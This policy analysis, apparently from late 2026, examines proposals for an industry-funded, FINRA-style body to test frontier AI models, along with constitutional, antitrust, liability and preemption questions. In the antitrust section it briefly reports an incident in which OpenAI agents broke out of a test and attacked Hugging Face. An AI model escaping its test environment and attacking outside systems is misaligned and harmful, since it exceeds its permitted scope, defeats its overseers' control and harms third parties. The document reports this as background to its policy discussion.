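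| Who tests models? | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Unclear | Outside organizations, and possibly the body itself |
| Can it block a release? | Not at first; later, a model would have to pass to enter the US market | No such power reported | No such power reported |
| Who supervises it? | The federal government; Hassabis named no agency | The SEC | Nobody outside the industry |

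Hassabis's proposal is the most complete, partly because he published it himself, while the other two are known through leaks. Some of the details missing from the Treasury's column may have been in the draft order but left out of the reporting.

The proposals differ mainly in who could overrule the companies. Under Hassabis's plan, companies would pay for the body, but the government would oversee it and could eventually enforce its results. The same companies would found the Standards Authority, and no public agency could replace its board, reject its rules or order a member to comply. Its standards could still become influential if insurers, large customers or a later law adopted them.

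### Objections

Sacks made the most direct case against any such body. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that he at first signalled that he could live with the May order, but then feared both compulsion and abuse by a future administration. Hassabis's essay gives grounds for the fear of compulsion, because it proposes starting with voluntary testing and quickly making it mandatory. Anyone who opposes mandatory testing therefore has reason to resist even a mild voluntary stage.

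He also worried about speed. Chinese companies could release models such as Kimi K3 without waiting for an American review, while their American rivals spent up to a month in testing. Hassabis's answer was to apply the rules to foreign and open models too. That would work reasonably well against a company that sells access to a model in the United States, but an open-weight model can spread through copies that no regulator controls. American companies can also lose time without a standing review process, as Anthropic did in June when its best models were offline for 18 days. A predictable review might delay companies less than sudden government intervention, but only if officials gave up using their other powers.

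A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can correct a fault after release, but the developer of an open model cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Tests before release are therefore more important for open models, and requirements to fix problems afterwards are harder to meet. Hassabis offered open-source representatives seats on the board. 李 reports that Meta and many open-model developers would probably be outside the Standards Authority's first round of evaluations, but that its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the body would become a barrier to entry, with open-model developers having little say in standards they might later have to meet.

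Smaller companies worry about the cost of compliance. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. A startup would have to acquire them. Critics warn that this could lead to regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies. Hassabis's exemption for less capable models partly addresses this concern, because most startups would never reach the threshold. It would not help a new company that caught up with the leading ones and then had to satisfy a body that those companies had funded and whose first tests they had helped write.

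Some critics wanted stronger oversight. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised the idea of the industry policing itself, according to Stan. The Council on Foreign Relations article, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, is more sympathetic. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. They thought a body modelled on FINRA could be a reasonable solution but identified several weaknesses in the design:

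- Companies that pay for their own evaluation resemble the banks and other issuers that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA gives public governors a majority on its board, but critics still worry that the board's priorities can drift away from the public's.
- Testers would hold early access to every leading model, which would make the body a major target for spies. Some of its findings would be national security secrets, unlike anything a FINRA inspection has turned up.
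- Developers currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. An independent tester still sees only what a company lets it see.
- Researchers have no settled way to measure what a frontier model can do, and a certificate issued on one day may be out of date after the next change to the model.
- Allied governments may not accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards.

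Their main remedy was to use only neutral, non-industry funds to write the definitions of "safe" and "tested", while letting companies fund shared testing equipment through an engineering organization such as MLCommons, which runs common benchmarks for AI. This is stricter than Hassabis's plan, in which one mostly industry-funded body would both write the tests and help to run them. But someone else would then have to pay for the standards, which is the problem industry funding was meant to solve.

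### What companies and officials would gain

Companies would mainly gain predictability. Anthropic and OpenAI complained that the government's restrictions in June were excessive, and Anthropic had no set procedure to follow while it negotiated. A standing body would tell developers in advance what tests their models faced and how long they would take, so companies could plan launches and make promises to customers. Hassabis also thought companies would like the status of being a frontier developer, which he called a "prestige kind of asset". An industry body could also make it easier for companies to argue for their separate requests on legal liability and antitrust law.

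An industry-funded body would give officials expertise without the government having to fund it. It could offer people who can evaluate frontier models salaries close to what companies pay, which the testing centre struggles to do. It would also let the administration show it was acting on AI oversight without creating an FDA-style agency for AI, which it had publicly resisted. Axios reported in July that officials privately admitted a completely hands-off approach was no longer tenable.

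The public would still have to pay for specialists at the supervising agency who could judge whether the tests were any good, and the government has trouble hiring such people. Without them, the SEC or another agency would have to accept what the body told it, and much of the body's knowledge would come from the companies.

### Where the plans stood in December

No government-backed standards body existed by early December 2026. Hassabis had wanted his proposed body to be running before the end of the year, but neither Congress nor any agency had adopted his design. In August he stopped running Google's AI work and became chair of Google DeepMind, and he has said he will spend more time on policy (The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026)). He could still lobby for the proposal, but no longer as the head of a company that would submit its models to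 the body.

Trump had not signed the Treasury's draft order. Wiles, who had been reviewing the original plan, left her post in November, and no public report describes her successor Stephen Miller's view of it. Bessent and Clayton, a former SEC chair, both belong to the Super Intelligence Force. Its report, due around the start of February, would be a natural place to revive the idea.

The Standards Authority had not launched either, as far as reliable public reporting to 4 December shows, but the companies' target was early 2027. The September accord, which Meta and Nvidia also signed, was moving faster. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a White House statement that the accord's signatories agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place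 by 31 January. The companies may therefore choose their auditors before the Standards Authority exists to decide which auditors are qualified.

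## How FINRA works and what an AI version would need

Hassabis and the Treasury officials who worked on a standards body both took FINRA as their model. FINRA is a private corporation, but it can fine a brokerage firm or expel it from the industry because Congress provided for those powers in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and its amendments. No comparable law exists for AI, so an AI body with the same structure would not have those powers.

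### How FINRA's powers work

The securities industry had private regulators long before it had a federal one. In a 2024 opinion, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, traced them to groups of traders who set their own rules centuries ago. Since 1938, brokers' associations have been able to register with the SEC and take on legal duties. FINRA took over that role in 2007, when it was formed from two older private regulators.

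FINRA has power over brokers because membership is compulsory for most of them. Federal law bars a registered broker from trading most securities unless it belongs to a registered association, such as FINRA, or trades only on an exchange of which it is a member. The SEC can exempt firms, but any other broker that leaves FINRA has to give up most of its business.

Congress did not require brokers to join an association until 1983. Before then, a firm could stay out and answer directly to the SEC, but an association could forbid its members to give outside firms better prices than they gave the general public. The U.S. Code still allows such a rule. Brokers therefore had a commercial reason to join for decades before the law required it. Congress could also start by giving AI developers a commercial reason to join, for example by reserving certain government contracts for members.

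The SEC can register an association only if it finds that the association has enough members, spread widely enough, to do its job. The association must admit any registered broker that the law does not disqualify, give members a fair say in choosing directors, and follow a fair procedure when it disciplines them. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can leave it short of money by refusing to pay, but an AI body might depend on half a dozen companies for its funding.

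FINRA writes its own rules but must file each proposed change with the SEC, which publishes it and takes public comments. According to the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, the SEC then has 45 days to approve the change, reject it or open formal proceedings, and it can usually take another 45. Formal proceedings can extend the process to 240 days from publication. If the SEC misses its deadline, the change counts as approved. The SEC must approve any change that is consistent with the Securities Exchange Act, even if the commissioners would prefer a different one. However, it can amend FINRA's rules through its own rulemaking.

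This timetable would be slow for AI. Hassabis wanted his proposed body to revise its tests perhaps every quarter, so it could replace them twice before a contested rule got through an SEC-style review. Some FINRA changes, including its fees and its interpretations of existing rules, take effect as soon as it files them, although the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. An AI body could adopt a general requirement to pass its tests and then update the tests as interpretations. Private staff would then make the most important decisions before any official had looked at them.

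The Act also requires FINRA to discipline members that break its rules or the securities laws, with sanctions that range from censure and fines to expulsion. FINRA must notify the SEC of each final sanction. The firm has 30 days to ask for a review, but asking does not automatically suspend the sanction. The SEC can uphold, reduce or cancel the sanction, and a firm that loses there can go to a federal appeals court.

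The SEC also supervises FINRA itself. It can restrict FINRA's activities, suspend or revoke its registration, and remove an officer or director who wilfully breaks the rules. FINRA charges the industry fees to pay for its work, and the Act requires those fees to be reasonable and fairly divided.

The table sets these powers beside what a private AI body could have relied on in early December 2026.

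| FINRA's power | Basis in the Exchange Act | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firms must join | Most trading is illegal without membership | None; a developer can refuse to join |
| Rules bind every member | SEC approval after public comment | Practices that companies agree to follow |
| Discipline up to expulsion | The Act requires sanctions and allows appeals to the SEC | Expulsion from a body that a developer does not need |
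| Compulsory fees | Reasonable fees, fairly divided | Contributions that companies choose to make |
| Federal supervision | The SEC can amend rules, remove officers and revoke registration | No agency with such powers over a private AI body |

The SEC could not fill these gaps under existing law. A registered securities association must reject anyone who is not a registered broker or dealer, and it may not use its authority under the Act to regulate matters unrelated to the Act's purposes. OpenAI therefore cannot join FINRA, and FINRA cannot set rules on whether a model helps people make biological weapons. The executive order that stalled in August could have directed officials to work with a private body, but it could not, on its own, have made it illegal to release a model without that body's approval.

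### Constitutional limits on private regulators

Even with a statute, an AI body would face constitutional challenges like those against FINRA. According to Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*, FINRA's opponents argue that it has too much government power for a private body or, if it is part of the government, that its officers were not appointed as the Constitution requires.

The argument about private power goes back to *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of their industry. Four years later, the Court upheld a replacement law that let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices, which a federal agency could approve, reject or change.

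In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the same distinction to a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets their contributions using a private company's projections. The justices upheld the arrangement by six votes to three because the private company only gives advice. The FCC appoints its board, approves its budget and can revise its figures. The majority thought it was enough that the figures had no effect without the FCC's approval, though the challengers complained that the FCC nearly always accepted them. In a separate opinion, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubted whether the doctrine against delegating power to private parties is viable at all, according to Venable's *Enduring Delegations* (2025).

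The AI proposals closely resemble the facts of the coal cases. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote release rules that bound Meta and every startup, they would be regulating their competitors, much as the coal producers did. Congress could reduce that problem by having an agency approve, change or reject each rule. Congress would also have to set the agency's policy goals and the limits of its authority, which would require deciding which dangers the tests should cover.

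The SEC has less control over FINRA than the FCC has over its private company. The SEC does not appoint FINRA's board or approve its budget, and some FINRA rules take effect without an SEC decision. Courts have not struck down these features, but copying them into a new statute would be risky.

Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, brought the most important recent case against FINRA. According to Carlton Fields' *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement*, FINRA accused Alpine of misappropriating more than $54.5 million from customers through excessive fees and misuse of funds. FINRA tried to expel the firm in an expedited proceeding, and Alpine sued to stop it.

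In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit gave Alpine a narrow victory. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that the court barred FINRA from enforcing an expulsion until the SEC had reviewed it. The judges thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body cannot shut a firm out of the industry on its own authority, and they found that expulsion could do irreparable harm before the SEC reached a decision. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) notes that the court did not decide Alpine's main constitutional challenges. It let FINRA continue the proceeding, over the partial dissent of Judge Justin Walker.

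The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in 2025. According to Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*, the Trump administration had opposed the appeal without defending FINRA's structure, arguing only that a dispute over a preliminary order was a poor occasion to settle such large questions. On 27 March 2026, another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, decided *Smith v. SEC and FINRA*, which the same law firm describes as a procedural win for FINRA that carried a substantive warning.

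Alpine's remaining claims went back to the trial court, where Judge Beryl Howell later dismissed the whole complaint. She held that FINRA is a private entity, so its officers do not need presidential appointment, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. FINRA had taken the same position before the Supreme Court, calling itself "a private self-regulatory organization" in its *Brief in Opposition* (2025). The D.C. Circuit has not decided whether she was right.

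An AI body would be fairly safe from legal challenge if it tested models and proposed rules to a government agency that had the final say. It would be most vulnerable if it could keep a company or a model off the market before any government official had reviewed the decision.

### Lessons from electricity and nuclear power

The electricity industry moved from voluntary standards to compulsory ones, as Hassabis proposed for AI. After a blackout across the north-eastern United States and Ontario in 1965, utilities set up a private reliability council in 1968, which wrote standards for keeping the grid stable but could not penalise utilities that ignored them. In August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people, and a joint American and Canadian investigation found that operators had violated several of the voluntary standards.

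Two years later, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, under which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certifies one private organization to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose the existing body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), and the first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007. Violations could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day. FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to address a problem, but it cannot write the standard itself, so it has less power over NERC's standards than the SEC has over FINRA's rules.

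During its voluntary years, NERC built up tested standards and experienced staff, which it had ready when Congress gave it legal authority. But that period lasted 37 years and ended only after a major failure, and the scheme could not become compulsory without Congress. Hassabis expected his first stage to be much shorter, but it would also need an act of Congress to become compulsory. Electrical engineers also had decades of experience with what makes a grid fail, while researchers have no settled way to measure the risks of a frontier model.

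The nuclear industry offers the best case for private oversight without statutory powers. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Its teams inspect and grade plants about every two years. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

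The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down, backs up the institute. The institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years but didn't get the changes it wanted. The commission closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the company's leaders a damning assessment, which helped force out senior executives. The institute's private pressure worked far better once the company could not run the plant without federal permission.

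A disaster at one frontier developer could bring restrictions on all of them, as was true of nuclear utilities in 1979. But those utilities mostly had regional monopolies and could share safety lessons without losing customers, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell competing products to the same buyers. AI developers also need no licence to release a model, so a private AI institute would have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to support it.

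### When a developer ignores the result

Suppose a standards body tests a new model and concludes that it can break into power plant control systems without human help. The developer thinks the test is flawed and releases the model the next day.

If membership in the body is voluntary, the release breaks no law. The body can warn officials, publish its finding if its agreement with the developer allows that, and expel the developer, which then no longer has to submit its models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years, with no external standard to stop it. The group campaigns for compulsory rules, and companies can have good reasons to revise a policy, but the group is right that no outside body could hold them to their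 promises.

Officials would still have their own powers. The FTC could sue if the developer had publicly promised to respect the body's findings, because breaking such a promise can deceive customers, but the case would take months or years. Commerce could restrict foreign access, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. It can act within hours, but it could not retrieve an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

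A contract would give the body its own legal claim against the developer. If the developer had promised in writing not to release a model that failed, the body could ask a judge to stop the launch. The body would have to learn of the planned launch in time and show that the contract covered the dispute and that money could not repair the harm. After the release, it would have trouble proving damages, because the public bears the risk and the body may have lost nothing. The contract could set a payment for a breach in advance, but courts refuse to enforce a sum that works as a punishment.

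A developer could also end its contract with the oversight body before releasing its next model, and a rival that never signed would not be bound by the body's rules. Companies that agree among themselves to hold back products risk an antitrust claim. The government could strengthen such contracts by refusing to buy models that failed the body's review, but that would matter little to a developer with few federal customers.

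Under a statute like the Exchange Act, the release itself would be illegal. Officials could seek a court order and penalties without proving that the developer had promised anything. The developer's best defence would probably come from Alpine's case. If the private body's finding had kept the model off the market before any agency reviewed it, the developer could argue that the body had used power that only the government may exercise.

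Congress could avoid that problem by imposing a short waiting period on every covered model and requiring an agency to confirm or overturn the body's finding before the period ends. The restriction would then come from Congress and the agency. This arrangement would work only if the agency had staff who could judge a disputed test within days.

A weaker statute could leave the developer free to release its model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that requires the government's testing centre to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a model, and a developer could release one if the centre missed its deadline. The institute points out that the requirement would be effective only to the extent that the centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Americans for Responsible Innovation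 wants designated federal agencies to have clear instructions to penalise developers that fail to address serious risks, and argues in its minimum requirements that political whims should not decide the consequences.

### What the public would no longer see

Moving oversight to a private body would exempt many of the companies' contacts from federal transparency law. FINRA's staff are not covered officials, so a firm that argues with them about a draft rule is not making a lobbying contact and does not have to list FINRA in its quarterly report. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to FINRA's files either. If an AI body had the same status, a developer could press its staff for months to raise a test threshold without creating a record that the public could request.

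The lobbying law already has a gap at the government's testing centre, because most of the centre's scientists are not covered officials. But their emails are agency records, so a requester can at least sue for them. The public would lose that right if the same conversations moved to a private tester.

Howell's ruling helps explain why the constitutional and disclosure questions are connected. Because a private body is not part of the government, it avoids the rules on appointing federal officers and generally avoids the open-records law. Congress could still require openness in the body's founding statute. The Exchange Act does some of this by requiring the SEC to publish FINRA's proposed rules for comment and FINRA to let the public look up brokers' records. Those duties don't cover the earlier discussions between FINRA's staff and member firms about what to propose.

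Documents a private body gives the government may also stay secret. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold reports that the nuclear institute had given it voluntarily, because the institute did not normally release such material to the public. An AI body that shared its test results with Commerce in confidence could expect similar protection under the exemption for commercial information.

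The lobbying law exempts talks between the SEC and self-regulatory organizations, but the exemption refers to bodies under the Exchange Act, so an AI body would probably not qualify even if the SEC supervised it. The body might have to register as a lobbying employer if its paid advocates approached SEC commissioners about its powers. The law would still not cover developers' conversations with the body.

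### Testing the Council on Foreign Relations advice

The Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy contains the most detailed published advice on designing such a body. They wrote in July that the choice of institutional form "was never the hard part". That is true of the organization chart, but giving the body legal power is harder, and they do not ask Congress for a law in any of their six recommendations. They accept that testing would become a condition of selling a model in the United States but do not explain who could impose it.

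The proposal would keep industry money out of the definition of "safe" and have separate organizations run the tests. FINRA and NERC, by contrast, each write and enforce their own standards with money from their industries, and a federal agency checks the result. Separate funding would make it less likely that developers wrote rules to suit themselves, which was part of the problem in *Carter Coal*. The strongest design would also require a federal agency's approval, because the Supreme Court's test depends on who makes the final decision.

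One proposal is to have RAND, a research organization with long experience of classified work, coordinate the evaluations with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. This would bring in people with different loyalties, but if the two organizations' findings had legal consequences, an agency would have more private organizations to supervise.

They also want companies to commit money and model access together for several years, including access to unreleased internal systems. This is sound advice for a body based on contracts, because a developer could not quietly withdraw one and keep providing the other. But the body would have no power over developers that refuse to sign. FINRA instead gets access through its rules, which require members to hand over records. It has no subpoena power, but a firm that refuses can lose its membership.

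They advise deciding in advance which results the public will see, which only the developer will see and which the government will classify. They warn that officials tend to expand national security designations if nobody defines them early. The secrecy around the June order's review framework is an example. A private body could promise to publish unclassified ratings, but it could not overrule an official who classified the underlying findings. Only a statute could oblige the government to keep the ratings public.

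To recruit testers, the authors propose scholarships in return for service, stable careers and rules on conflicts of interest. The conflict rules matter most, because the criminal law on federal officials' financial conflicts would not apply to a private body's staff. Without strict rules, an evaluator could judge a company while holding its shares or negotiating for a job there.

Practice in other industries supports the recommendation to certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, instead of one model on one day. Many of NERC's standards cover practices such as training operators and clearing trees near power lines, and the nuclear institute inspects how people run a plant. The proposal also calls for the body to admit that its early evaluations carry only provisional confidence. That admission could weaken an early attempt to block a release, because a developer would quote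 it in court. This is a reason to begin with duties to report, monitor and fix problems, which need less certainty than a ban.

The proposal would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest organizations and protect money for research on privacy and other rights. The Exchange Act is a poor model for the reserved seats because it requires only at least one director who represents investors and companies that issue securities and has no ties to brokers. FINRA's public majority comes from its own governing documents. The electricity law is stricter, since it requires NERC to be independent of the companies that own, operate and use the grid.

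NERC also shows that foreign participation can work. Canadian provinces have adopted its standards under their own laws, and Canadians take part in its governance. The Canadian and American grids are connected, so both countries have a reason to share one set of rules. Britain, South Korea or Japan would have less reason to accept an American AI certificate, especially if the tests behind it were secret.

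## What companies ask for in exchange

Frontier developers that offer to accept outside testing have also asked for limits on liability, permission to coordinate with competitors, and federal rules that override state AI laws. OpenAI presented relief from liability and state rules as part of a trade in its 2025 letter to the science office. Executive officials can recommend these legal changes or decline to bring cases, but almost everything the companies want requires an act of Congress.

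### Limits on liability

People injured by a company's carelessness can usually sue under tort law, which is mostly state law. A liability limit blocks some of these lawsuits or caps the damages. OpenAI and Google both asked the science office for limits in 2025, but the Action Plan did not include them. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that OpenAI had also backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms involving AI, but not whether OpenAI still held that position in September 2026.

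In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers when other people use their models to break the law.

Bessent took a harder line at a House Financial Services Committee hearing on 15 September. When Representative Juan Vargas, a California Democrat, asked what the administration was doing about AI safety, Bessent said the government should not give the labs a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". He argued that companies would be most careful if they remained liable for what they built, and urged members of both chambers not to consider a waiver.

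Three days earlier, Amodei had published an essay calling for slower AI development. He asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies. The waiver would apply to antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. It would let companies discuss safety without facing a conspiracy claim, but a person harmed by a model could still sue its developer.

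Bessent seems to have treated the two requests as one. He told the committee that the labs were saying they would all like to slow down if they got "a waiver on liability". Amodei's essay matches the part about slowing down but not the part about liability. Bessent may also have been thinking of private requests or OpenAI's earlier positions, which did concern liability for harm.

He repeated the charge on CNBC on 21 September, saying the labs had warned of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking for a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). The figure resembles an estimate from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at no more than 10%. Neither FedScoop nor Pringle identifies a document from that month in which a developer asked for protection from lawsuits over harm.

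Amodei rejected such protection in a second essay in November. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him as writing that AI regulation should not weaken "existing tort liability" and that obeying an AI law should not by itself protect a company in court. Amodei and Bessent agree that developers should stay liable, but Amodei also wants regulation.

Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but a court usually acts only after the harm has happened. The injured person may struggle to show that the developer was at fault rather than the person who misused its model. A company also cannot pay damages that exceed its own worth, so the threat of a lawsuit does less to prevent the largest harms. These are good reasons to doubt that liability could replace testing before release, though they do not weaken Bessent's case against an exemption.

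### Bessent's warning about regulatory capture

At the same hearing, Bessent said large labs must not achieve "regulatory capture because that will stop innovation". He called for more American open-source models, partly to compete with China. According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, he also accused Chinese developers of stealing from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

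The warning is somewhat at odds with the standards body that Bessent had reportedly helped to develop in July, since AI companies would have helped to set its rules. He may have thought that the banks and the SEC would guard against capture. His concern applies more strongly to the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing, which would have no federal supervisor.

### Why coordination is legally risky

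The antitrust request is part of a three-step plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers needed more time for safety work because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors. He also cited a July incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His first step was to give outside evaluators continuing access to each company. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, some of which he called "legally challenging" without government support. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments.

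Accounts differ on how much the antitrust waiver would cover. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes it as protection for developing safety standards together. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes it as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Safety standards carry less antitrust risk than limits on pace. A waiver for discussions would not necessarily protect an agreement that came out of them.

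Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds, including price fixing and agreements between competitors to limit output, are usually illegal whatever the justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a court could treat a joint pause as a limit on output because the companies would be agreeing to hold back products.

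Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that bidding would lead to dangerous work. The justices held that an industry cannot defend itself under the Sherman Act by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on people who never bought the product, but a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out.

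The legal risk depends on how companies arrange a pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product. A formal agreement carries the most legal risk. The terms that make a pause credible, such as notification, verification and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove the agreement existed.

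Amodei wanted a joint commitment because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less cautious rivals. Bessent told CNBC that the labs "can slow down any time they want to". A company can do so on its own, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training after the July incident, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

Agreeing on safety standards normally carries less antitrust risk than agreeing to slow down, but a standard can keep a competitor out of the market. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire safety association's meeting with new members to vote down approval of plastic conduit. The steel companies argued that they were in effect lobbying, because many governments adopted the association's code as law. The Court refused them antitrust immunity. Open-source developers could raise a similar complaint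 if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote tests that only closed models could pass.

### The protection that exists now

Companies already have several forms of partial protection.

| Protection | What it offers | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter | A statement of whether the department intends to challenge a planned arrangement | Lawsuits by states and private plaintiffs, and a later change of mind by the department |
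| National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for joint research | Rule-of-reason treatment, and single instead of triple damages if the partners notify the government | Most agreements to limit the partners' other research |
| The same act, for standards organizations | Similar protection for the organization | The companies that take part |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | An exemption for exchanging information on cyber threats | Biological risks, loss of control over AI, and the pace of development |
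| Defense Production Act, for voluntary agreements | A defence against federal and state antitrust claims | Anything outside an agreement that the government sponsors for national defence |
| Constitutional protection for petitioning | Freedom to lobby jointly for a law | Private agreements on how to do business |

None of these clearly covers a slowdown that the companies organize themselves. Companies can use a review letter to test an idea with the government, but the department can revise the letter later, as it did in 2020 with one it had given IEEE, an engineering standards body, five years earlier. Holland & Knight also considers the existing statutory protection only partial and recommends that companies involve the government.

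The law on standards organizations would protect the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI only if the authority had the kind of procedures that Circular A-119 describes, including openness, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. A group run by three developers would probably fail that test. Even if it passed, the law would not protect the developers themselves.

The Defense Production Act is the closest thing to an antitrust waiver that executive officials can grant without new legislation. The president or a delegated official must find a threat to national defence, and the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate pandemic medical supplies. Applying it to AI would be a stretch, but officials who restricted Anthropic's models on national security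 grounds might be able to justify it.

The Justice Department and the FTC could also issue guidance. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened a joint inquiry into replacing them. Felstead reports that several submissions ask for protection for AI labs that work together on safety. Guidance could explain when the agencies would apply the rule of reason to a pause, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses.

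### What happened to the antitrust request

Congress had an antitrust proposal before Amodei published his essay. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, reports that Senators Banks, a Republican, and Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill in July 2026 to give an antitrust exemption to AI labs that share information about threats. This exemption would be much narrower than one covering joint limits on development. OpenAI lobbied for this kind of antitrust protection in the third quarter, but its filing does not show which officials heard the request.

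Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies resisted Amodei's wider proposal because they feared it would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* repeats the objection about compliance costs for newcomers and also questions the independence of METR, which Amodei favours as an evaluator. METR gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Its independence matters because outside evaluators would be the main check on companies that used a safety waiver to collude.

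A voluntary slowdown would not necessarily entrench the leaders, since competitors outside it could catch up, but it could save participants money on training and let them sell their current models for longer. Compulsory rules would protect the leaders more by also holding back their rivals, and Amodei prefers regulation that covers every American frontier company.

Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The next day, Chris Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

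On 18 September four consumers filed a class action in California, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an injunction. Stan reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer, the other executives' support as acceptance, and the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

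The plaintiffs have a hard case to prove. An executive who publicly supports a slower pace has not necessarily promised a competitor anything, and asking the government for permission is ordinary when the law is unclear. Lehane's confirmation of joint work helps the plaintiffs more, although work on common tests would not be an agreement to slow down. Even a weak case can deter cooperation, because the companies have to pay lawyers and may have to hand over internal messages.

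The government had granted no waiver when the consumers sued, and public reporting through early December shows none since. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development. Such a law would remove much of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

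### Federal override of state AI laws

States have passed their own AI laws. California, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Companies that want one set of national rules asked the executive branch for help, though OpenAI and Google both acknowledged in 2025 that Congress would have to act. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill.

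Trump increased the pressure on states with an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directed the FTC to write the policy statement it released in draft in July 2026, and told the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

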